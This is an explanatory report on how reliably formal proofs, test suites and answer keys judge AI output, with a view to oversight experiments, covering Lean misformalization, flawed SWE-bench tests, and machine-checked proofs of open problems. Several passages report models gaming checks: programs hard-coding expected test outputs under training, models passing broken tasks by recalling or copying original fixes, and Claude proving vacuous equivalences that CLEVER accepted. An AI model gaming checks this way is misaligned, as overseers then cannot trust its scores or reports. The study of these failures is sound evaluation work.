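Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, tried to prevent misformalization by having six experienced Lean users write the benchmark's 200 graduate-level statements and at least one other person review each. A similar procedure still left many errors in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). People translated and reviewed 50 theorems from this leading journal, and the team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the fault was in the published paper, which had left out an assumption (usually a trivial one) without which the theorem is false. A word-for-word translation of these theorems would have been unprovable, so the translator had to work out what the mathematicians meant. The team fixed these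 problems before release and knows of no others.

The same paper counts 511 merged corrections for misformalization in FormalConjectures, a public repository of 3,604 formal statements. Some statements may have needed several corrections, so this isn't an error rate either. By contrast, *M2F* (2026) reports that a human expert checked the machine-written translation of every textbook theorem in its matched tests against the source and changed none. Textbook statements are probably easier to translate than research statements, but after the *Annals* experience one would want a second audit before concluding that no errors remain.

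Reviewers don't always share a standard. *SemantEq* (2026) describes a review of translations that people had labelled equivalent to the original. The new reviewers changed 102 labels to "non-equivalent", partly because they compared each translation with a reference formalization instead of the prose. They reviewed only the positive labels, so labels could change only from equivalent to non-equivalent. *Fyan* (2026) grades translations instead of passing or failing them. Its middle grade covers changes such as a theorem stronger than the original. Of the 51 statements with that grade, experts had called 18 consistent with the text and 33 inconsistent. A stronger theorem implies the intended one but may be much harder to prove, which matters when measuring a prover's ability.

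### When the reference specification is wrong

Verified programming has the same problem, because a correctness proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal account of what the program must do. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. For each problem, a model reads an English description and writes a specification in Lean. To get credit, it must prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

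Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on CLEVER. The first version of their paper reported that 98.8% of the model's specifications were arguably valid and that the benchmark accepted 81.3%. But the first figure is a share of all 161 problems, and the second covers only the 80 whose reference material the team judged sound. The counts in the current version allow a comparison on the same problems:

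| Problems | Valid specification | Accepted by CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| All 161 | 98.8% | 41.6% |
| The 80 judged sound | 97.5% | 81.3% |

Most of the gap comes from the reference specifications. The team judged 80 of the 161 to be wrong, and one more problem relies on a faulty helper function. For another 13 problems, the reference is sound but none of the model's valid specifications matched it, because the English allows more than one reading. The readings most often differ on which inputs the function has to handle.

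Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain recurring mistakes in Lean. The most common, found in 15 problems, is writing "and" instead of "if ... then". For example, a specification might be meant to require that *if* a list is non-empty, the program returns its largest number. With "and", the specification also requires the list to be non-empty, so no program can satisfy it when given an empty list.

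Specifications that no program can meet also undermine CLEVER's test of equivalence. The theorem to prove has the form

$$\forall f.\ \big(\forall x.\ P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x.\ Q(f,x)\big),$$

which means that any program *f* satisfies specification *P* on all inputs exactly when it satisfies specification *Q* on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either one, both sides are false for every *f*, and the equivalence holds even if *P* is about sorting and *Q* is about prime numbers. Claude proved two such empty equivalences, and CLEVER accepted them.

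A model may wrongly attribute its low score to errors in the answer key, so the team checked Claude's verdicts by hand and compared them with those of two other systems, based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. At least one of the two judged the reference to be at fault on 77 of the 81 problems, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted the audit's verdicts. Two earlier efforts with automated testing had found only 18 and 10 defective entries. The programming stage alone exposed only about half of the faulty references, because a model can often write a program that meets a bad specification and prove that it does.

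### Can people just check the question?

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees the promise of formal methods in this division of labour, where a verifier checks the answer and a human checks the question. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short but has a proof of hundreds of pages that few people could audit. If someone proves it in Lean, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. Miranda admits that this isn't trivial and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Still, he argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, so people can continue to oversee models whose arguments nobody can follow.

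Fermat's Last Theorem suits the argument well because many people who could never follow its proof could check its formal statement. The theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. To check the Lean version, a reader needs to know what addition and powers are, and to notice that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement must exclude 0, because otherwise 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample.

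Most research theorems use definitions that the project itself introduces, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Miranda accepts that the human has to understand "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions", which he calls a much smaller object than the proof. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that measures how much smaller. For a chosen theorem, it discards everything that matters only to the proof and keeps the items that could change the theorem's meaning.

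| Theorem | Items it depends on | Items left to check |
|---|---|---|
| A form of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| A construction of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| A step towards Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 885 | 105 |
| A lemma about a digital signature scheme | 25 | 18 |

So Miranda is right about the prime number theorem, where only the statement is left to check, but much less so about the signature scheme, where most of the work consists of definitions. The counts also leave out Lean's standard library and Mathlib, which Yanahama and Sannai take on trust. A specialist who already knows the library's definition of a probability measure can also trust the libraries, but someone who doesn't know what a probability measure is can't check the list, even if it has only one item.

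Small differences in unfamiliar definitions can matter a great deal. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) found one in a project on sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members. In the original theorem, a single constant works for every such set. The Lean version introduces the constant after the set, so the constant can differ from set to set, which makes the claim weaker. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report another case, from OpenAI's recent collection of machine-written mathematics. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, and the formal version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, but without that note a reader new to the concept would have been unlikely to notice it.

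One could ask a model to read the definitions instead. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 statements from real Lean projects, 110 of them misaligned with the source, and supplied the definitions each one depends on. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly, while answering "misaligned" every time would have scored 56%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the first draft of the reference labels and passed only the cases it was unsure about to a human, so shared mistakes would count as correct. Venturim and colleagues saw errors in both directions on a set of 98 items. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, 17.9% of the results that their tool reported as fully formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistake but recognised only about half of the items that were. (There were only seven of those, each judged three times.)

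These models are useful for finding errors, as the *Annals* audit showed. But a supervisor who relies on a model to confirm that a definition is right is again trusting a judgement they can't check.

### What the label "beyond human" applies to

People call a problem unsolved, or beyond human ability, based on its ordinary mathematical version. The checker scores the formal version, and the label applies to that version only if the translation preserved the difficulty. The translation failed to do so for Problem 124 on the list of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version weaker than what Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. Before then, an experimenter could have chosen the formal statement as a task that no mathematician had been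 able to solve.

In CLEVER, by contrast, two of the programming exercises depend on open mathematical questions, one of them the Collatz conjecture. Proving the required programs correct may well be beyond any living person, but this difficulty is unrelated to the skill the exercises were meant to test.

A mistranslation does less harm if everyone in the experiment works from the formal statement and the only question is whether a submitted proof establishes it, because the checker can verify a proof of the mistranslated theorem as well as a proof of the intended one. But to claim that the task exceeds human ability, the experimenter needs evidence about the formal statement itself, such as competent people's failed attempts at that exact version.

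The safest choices are problems like Fermat's Last Theorem, which have a short statement in familiar terms and a very hard proof. Choosing only such problems rules out much of modern mathematics. If nobody available understands the definitions, the checker can still establish that a proof is valid, but nobody can confirm that it solves the intended problem.

Provers can help find some of the faults. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, lets an AI agent submit a machine-checked proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that several specifications contradict one another. The experimenter then doesn't mistake a broken task for a hard one. This doesn't detect a statement that is consistent and provable but easier than the original. An unexpectedly short proof is a good reason to suspect that the statement is too easy, and someone who knows the subject then has to compare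 the definitions with the source.

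## How well do test suites, execution and answer keys judge correctness?

Most programming and mathematics benchmarks score programs by running them on chosen inputs and mathematical solutions by comparing their final answers with an answer key, without using formal statements. Both methods take far less effort than proof. But a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

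### How code is scored

HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 short Python problems, shows the basic procedure. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and a description of what the function should do. The scoring software runs the model's code in a sandbox on hidden tests and counts it as correct only if it passes all of them. The tests have to stay hidden because a model that can run them can find out which of its answers are right.

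A model's attempts at the same problem vary, so researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which for a single problem where *c* of *n* attempts passed is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all failed. If 2 of 10 attempts passed, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

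SWE-bench applies the same idea to real software. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the developers of an open-source project later resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. One group of hidden tests fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. A second group passes both before and after the fix, and catches patches that break something else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

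### How many bugs survive testing?

Suppose that a bug affects a share *p* of all possible inputs and that a tester picks inputs at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − *p*, so the bug survives *n* independent tests with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each test independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing a bug, the bug has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tests. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 tests. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* gives the example of a bug ten times rarer, which survives 1,000 tests about 90% of the time.

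Programmers usually test cases that often cause trouble, such as empty lists and negative numbers, rather than choosing inputs at random. Their tests therefore catch the mistakes they anticipate far more often than the formula suggests, but may never trigger others. Java's standard library had a bug in its binary search for nearly a decade. The code found the middle of a list by adding two positions, and the sum overflowed only when the list was longer than any used in the tests.

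The formula also assumes that the program was chosen independently of the tests, which is false when programs are selected for passing them. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a hard problem. One is correct, and each of the other 99 has a bug that affects 0.1% of inputs. About 36 of the faulty programs will pass 1,000 random tests, as will the correct one. Although the tests were more likely than not to catch each bug, about 97% of the programs that passed are wrong.

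Training on test results is a stronger form of selection because it changes which programs the model writes. As with the Lean provers, it reinforces any program that passes the tests. For example, a program that stores the expected outputs for the tested inputs and returns 0 for everything else will always pass, even though it is wrong on almost all inputs. Experimenters can cause a milder version of this problem by comparing many training runs on one test suite and keeping the highest-scoring one.

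The formula holds again if the experimenter draws new random inputs after the program is final, because the program can't have been fitted to them. But then someone has to know the right output for each new input.

### Wrong programs that pass

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, got the expected outputs from HumanEval's own reference solutions. Their system, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs for each problem and then altered them automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It ran the program being tested and the reference solution on each input and compared the results. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per problem from under 10 to 764.

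One of ChatGPT's programs was supposed to return the elements common to two lists, in sorted order. The program sorted them correctly but then converted the result into a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests happened not to reveal this, but a new test with 6, 8 and 1 in both lists did. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k from the extra tests was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on *k*. Two models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in some of the reference solutions, which can cause correct programs to be marked wrong.

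Estimates of how many passing SWE-bench patches are wrong depend heavily on how thoroughly the patches are checked. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined the 11,041 passing patches that the top 30 systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to write tests for the code around each fix, then plausible wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and finally tests that rejected those patches. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the submitted patches, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In the same study, tests from an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the submitted patches.

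*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) searched even harder for wrong patches that pass the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each passing patch, another model tried to write a test that the patch failed and the developers' own fix passed. Only 58.2% of all tasks had a patch that survived, so almost a third of the passing patches failed the audit. (The paper describes the difference of 26.8 percentage points as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all tasks, so the paper slightly understates the problem.) The audit may overestimate the rate of false passes, meaning wrong answers that the checker accepts, because an issue rarely specifies what should happen on every input, and a patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong.

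Tests from programming contests seem to do much better, perhaps because their writers expect wrong submissions and try to catch them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests rejected four, or 1.85%. Another study, cited in the paper, found a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101. LeetCode also uses a finite set of tests, so the true rates could be higher.

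Passing tests is also a lower standard than the one developers apply. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers care about more than correctness, so their rejection rate is not a false-pass rate. METR also cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

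### Right programs that fail

A false fail is a right answer that the checker rejects. False fails are common in SWE-bench because the project's developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI audited two versions of the benchmark in 2026, first in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and then in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

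| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 (the public part) |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Why OpenAI chose them | Its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automatic filter flagged them as possibly broken |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement; separately, five engineers per task |
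| Tasks judged broken | 59.4% of those reviewed | 200 (agents and researcher); 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | About 16% | 27.4%; 34.1% |

The widely quoted 59.4% applies only to the 138 of 500 tasks that a strong model often failed, where one would expect to find broken tests. If the other 362 were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%, still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI once estimated. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% of all 731. It did not review the 445 that the filter passed, so this figure could also be too low. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is a narrower category than "broken".

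In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that require unimportant details of the developers' solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the task description doesn't ask for. For example, one task describes a single issue in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests cover three issues that the developers fixed together.

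These faulty tests can reject an honest, correct solution, but a model can pass them if it remembers the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's team considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model recalled this parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice after the second audit. By then, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%, more than the share of sound tasks. At least 8% of all tasks must therefore be both broken and passed, or 14% by the engineers' count. Some of these have tests that are too weak, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Models may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds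 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests are no better at catching mistakes. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on Verified. Researchers who choose a benchmark for its difficulty therefore can't assume that its tests are reliable.

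Adding tests to reduce false passes can cause false fails. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too specific to the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them by hand. Some of the remaining cases are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert a database password to text. The original tests used only text passwords, so they may have missed a bug. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention any other kind of password, so the new test may require something the task didn't ask for.

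### Testing a rule instead of an output

EvalPlus can test a program on any number of inputs only because it has a reference solution. Property-based tests don't need one because they check a rule that every output must satisfy. For a function that sorts a list, the rule is that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. Both parts are necessary because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. A tool such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates random lists and checks the rule on each. The inputs are still a random sample, so a rare bug goes undetected with the probability given by the formula.

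A formal specification can state such a rule for every input, and a proof then covers all of them. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, gives the example of removing the item at position *k* from a list. The precondition requires *k* to be smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition requires the output to be one item shorter, with everything before position *k* unchanged and everything after it moved one place toward the front. To get full credit, a model has to prove that its program satisfies the postcondition whenever the precondition holds.

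*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) automatically translated property-based tests into Lean specifications, succeeding for 2,623 of 7,413 tests collected from public Python projects. The translations need checking. When the translating model failed to infer a function's return type, it used a type with only one possible value, which made the theorem trivially true, so Dougherty and colleagues filter out these cases. Three recent models solved an average of 70% of a sample of easier problems and 49% of a harder sample. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model on VERINA, produced a proof for 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt. The two benchmarks differ, but models have clearly become much better at such proofs.

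### Do coding benchmarks need proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that however many tests a benchmark has, a program can pass them all and still behave wrongly on another input. Better tests catch known kinds of mistake, but the next generation of models makes mistakes that those tests miss. Some properties, such as whether a program always finishes, can't be established by any general testing procedure, though someone may still be able to prove them for a particular program.

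They support this with six bugs from SWE-bench projects that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in a SymPy function that generates derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so the bug had no effect on lists that were already in order. Given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a derangement, although neither item had moved. A short Lean specification rules this out for every list. But a function that rejected everything would also satisfy the specification, because it doesn't require the function to find all derangements. Amrollahi and colleagues limited each specification to the one property that the bug violated, and they picked the six clearest cases from about twenty attempts.

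Specifications can be wrong too, as the faulty references in CLEVER showed. Amrollahi and colleagues accept this but think a specification is easier to review than a test suite, because it is a single statement with a precise meaning, while reviewers of a test suite have to work out what its examples were supposed to establish. They consider faulty specifications the only serious way to cheat a proof-based benchmark. They also describe bugs in Lean's kernel as rare, which looks optimistic after the summer of 2026.

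Proof-based scoring also produces many false fails if the model has to supply the proof. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for all 189 VERINA tasks, then had up to 50 attempts to prove each one correct and up to 50 more to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong. Another 113 passed their tests but remained undecided, and Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of these are probably correct. Counting only proved programs as correct would make the score depend as much on the model's skill at proof as on its skill at programming.

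SWE-Proof, by Ma and colleagues, is the largest attempt so far to apply proofs to ordinary software. It provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When given a correct specification, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on an average of 95.1% of the tasks, up from 85.0%. It saw no such gain when it wrote its own specification. An audit accepted only 56% of the model's specifications. The rejected ones usually covered only some of the functions involved in a fix.

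The guarantee in SWE-Proof still depends partly on testing. The verified program is a model of the Python code, written in a language that a proof tool can handle. To check that the two agree, Ma and colleagues ran a version of the model and the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs, and had language models look for discrepancies. By the survival formula, a difference that affects one input in 100,000 would escape 100,000 random tests about 37% of the time. They acknowledge that their claim "is not a proof".

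### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most mathematics benchmarks ask for a number or a short expression and compare it with a stored answer. The comparison may match the text exactly, or it may test whether the two expressions are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Much of the training that has made models good at mathematics uses the same method to assign rewards. The method can fail if the stored answer is wrong, which was one reason so many problems in FrontierMath had to be corrected. It can also accept a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes.

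Random guessing is easy to allow for, since it succeeds on a quarter of four-option questions and on one in a thousand questions with a three-digit answer. But a model that tests a few small cases and assumes the pattern continues will be right much more often than by guessing at random, and training on final answers rewards this shortcut whenever it works.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people with advanced mathematical training grade every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. The grading took over 500 hours. The graders judged 58% of the 1,860 steps correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

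These figures don't show how often a right answer comes from wrong reasoning. Over three quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs, and some of the flawed solutions reached a wrong answer. The rate surely varies with the problem and the model, so an experimenter who needs it would have to get experts to grade the steps in a sample of solutions whose answers match the key.

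Using a model to grade the steps is cheaper but less reliable. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 graders that Pandit and colleagues tested, with 86.5% accuracy on individual steps (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect ones). It scored only 70.6% when it had to find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there was none. Many weaker graders marked almost every step as correct.

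An answer key checks only the final answer, so an oversight experiment that relies on one may not compare supervisors fairly. Suppose two supervisors read a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument. One notices the error and rejects the solution, and the other accepts it because the answer looks familiar. Scoring against the answer key counts the first supervisor as wrong and the second as right. A proof assistant would reject the argument, as the first supervisor did, provided that someone has turned the problem into a correct formal statement and the student writes its argument as a formal proof.

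## Where do problems that no human can solve come from, and who settles them?

Experimenters who want to test oversight beyond the level of the best expert need questions that no participant can answer but whose answers are certain. Some open problems qualify once a machine-checked proof has settled them. Experimenters can also start from a solution they already have and generate a problem from it, called a planted problem, or simulate a small world and decide in advance what is true in it.

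### Open problems that a machine-checked proof has settled

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part one-half. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems for which the institute offers million-dollar prizes.

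Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Newspapers reported a 250,000-page written version, but he later said this was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Within a day or so of publication, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, announced their "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint announcement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes, certifies both the formal statement and the proof.

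*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled. The five main theorems, which cover the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalization of it, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, an independent kernel, also checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors.

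There is also good evidence that Alpöge proved the intended statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib well over a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored that statement to this proof. All five theorems match the standard Mathlib versions, according to the illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In the Lean community's chat archive, a participant argued in December 2025 that people should agree on how to specify target theorems before such claims arrived.

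On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Comparator with six kernels. Two of the kernels come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument, so a kernel bug is a very unlikely explanation. Rubinstein ran Comparator without its sandbox because his cluster does not allow it, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT used the sandbox and got the same result.

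There is not yet a complete proof that people can read. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, a 265-page draft, derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality, which he reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard. Soon after the announcement, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided about the prize and that its rules predate AI, according to TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor*. An experimenter doesn't have to wait for a readable proof or a prize decision, because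 scoring an answer requires knowing only that the theorem is true.

The Riemann Hypothesis was the second Millennium problem for which an AI company's researchers announced a solution in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that its system took less than a week to solve it. OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

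Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has also announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. This gives experimenters a machine-checkable proof, though it did not settle an open question, since Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

Paul Erdős's open questions offer a larger supply of less famous problems. The Lean FRO's timeline records that Problem 707 was resolved in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that a language model wrote it to a person's instructions. For each such claim, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, since Aristotle's solution to Problem 124 turned out to prove a weakened version. OpenAI's collection of machine-written mathematics needs the same check, because at least one formal statement omits a condition that the manuscript includes. A human referee still has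 to settle any manuscript that has no formal proof.

The supply of problems also depends on someone having written a usable formal statement of each one. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, which predates the Riemann proof, has no such statement for the Hodge conjecture and marks that entry "not a valid target".

Famous theorems make poor test questions because there are few of them and the answers soon become common knowledge. If a model's training data includes news from after November 2026, it probably includes reports that the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Steps inside the proofs are more promising. The declarations that Rubinstein checked include many intermediate results that no person has read, and an experimenter could ask a supervisor to judge a sample of them. The sample would need filtering because many declarations are definitions or trivial results, and Alpöge himself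 described the code as "full of garbage". It would also contain only true statements, so a supervisor who approved everything would get a perfect score.

### An unproved statement is not a false one

A prover's failure to prove a statement doesn't show that the statement is false, so collecting such failures is not a reliable way to get false statements. A true statement can be too hard for the prover, or the prover can run out of time. Kurt Gödel also showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms. The Riemann Hypothesis went without a proof for 167 years, and anyone who labelled unproved statements as false would have been wrong about it throughout.

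The checker can establish that a statement is false only with a proof of its negation. The experimenter therefore gives the prover two tasks for each statement *P*, one to prove *P* and one to prove not-*P*.

| Proof of *P* | Proof of not-*P* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Not found | True |
| Not found | Found | False |
| Not found | Not found | Unsettled |
| Found | Found | The checker or its axioms are faulty |

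One counterexample proves the negation of a claim about every number. Christian Goldbach believed that every odd number above 1 is a prime plus twice a square (allowing 0 as a square). For example, 21 is 19 + 2 × 1. The claim holds for every odd number from 3 to 5,775 and fails at 5,777. A program can find the failure by trying all the possibilities, and Lean can confirm it by calculation. Proving that a claim has no exceptions usually takes an argument that covers infinitely many cases at once.

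Some of the Millennium problems can be solved by proving either answer. Reservoir lists separate targets for P = NP and P ≠ NP. It lists four for Navier–Stokes, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. Two are statements that smooth solutions always exist, and two that they can break down. An experimenter who writes both versions of each statement can at least recognize a disproof when a prover finds one.

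### When the prover decides which questions count

Even with both versions, a prover will leave many statements unsettled, which makes a supervisor's accuracy hard to measure. Suppose a supervisor judges 100 statements true or false, and a prover then settles 40 of them. If the supervisor was right on 34 of those 40, its accuracy on the settled statements is 85%. It could be wrong or right about all of the other 60, so its accuracy over the full 100 could be anywhere from 34% to 94%.

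In general, if the prover settles a share *s* of the statements and the supervisor is right on a share *a* of those, then

$$sa \;\le\; \text{overall accuracy} \;\le\; sa + (1-s).$$

The width of this range is 1 − *s*, the share left unsettled. Adding statements doesn't narrow it. If the prover settles 400 of 1,000 statements and the supervisor gets 340 of those 400 right, the range is still 34% to 94%.

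The 85% would be a good estimate for all 100 statements if the settled ones were a random sample. But they are the ones the prover could handle, and many of them are probably easy for the supervisor too, especially if both are language models with similar training. In that case, 85% is too high. It could also be too low, because a theorem with a tedious but routine proof may be easy for the prover but hard for the supervisor to follow.

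If a second supervisor is right on 30 of the same 40 statements, its overall accuracy is between 30% and 90%. The first supervisor is better on the settled statements, but the second could still be better on all 100.

A stronger prover narrows the range and can reveal the direction of the bias. Suppose a new model settles 20 more statements, and the first supervisor was right on 12 of them. The range shrinks to between 46% and 86%. The supervisor's accuracy on the new batch is only 60%, which suggests that the original 85% overstated its overall accuracy and that the remaining 40 statements may be harder still.

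The experimenter could instead claim accuracy only for statements that the prover can settle. That claim is sound, but it leaves out the hardest questions, just as GPQA Diamond leaves out the questions that its experts answered incorrectly.

### Problems built around their answers

Planted problems avoid this gap because the experimenter knows every answer from the start. For instance, the experimenter can multiply two primes, show only the product, and ask whether it has a factor between 1 and some bound. If the primes are 101 and 103, the product is 10,403, and its only other factors are 1 and itself. The answer is then yes for a bound of 102 and no for a bound of 100.

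This works at any size, even for 600-digit products that nobody can factor, because software can find and multiply two 300-digit primes in seconds. The experimenter can also prove either answer afterwards. A single division confirms a factor below the bound, and revealing both primes confirms that there is none, since anyone can multiply them and test them for primality.

A supervisor should not be able to guess the answers without considering the factors. If the bound were always tiny when the answer is no, a supervisor could do well by looking at the bound alone. One solution is to pair questions that have the same bound and numbers of almost the same size, so that only the factors distinguish them. For example, 10,379 has a factor below 100, since it equals 97 × 107, while 10,403 does not.

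The student should answer only yes or no, since even a weak supervisor could check a factor by division. The student also has to be able to find the answer. On a six-hundred-digit product, even today's strongest model would have to guess. It would know no more than its supervisor, so the experiment couldn't test whether the supervisor can draw out knowledge it lacks. A sixty-digit product is more useful because a student with ordinary factoring software can answer, while a supervisor without a computer cannot. But the student's advantage then comes from a tool rather than better reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a student that understands more.

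### Theorems and programs in bulk

In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generate families of problems from templates and state each problem in both Lean and English. One family concerns Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. The prover has to show in Lean either that a given machine eventually stops or that it runs forever.

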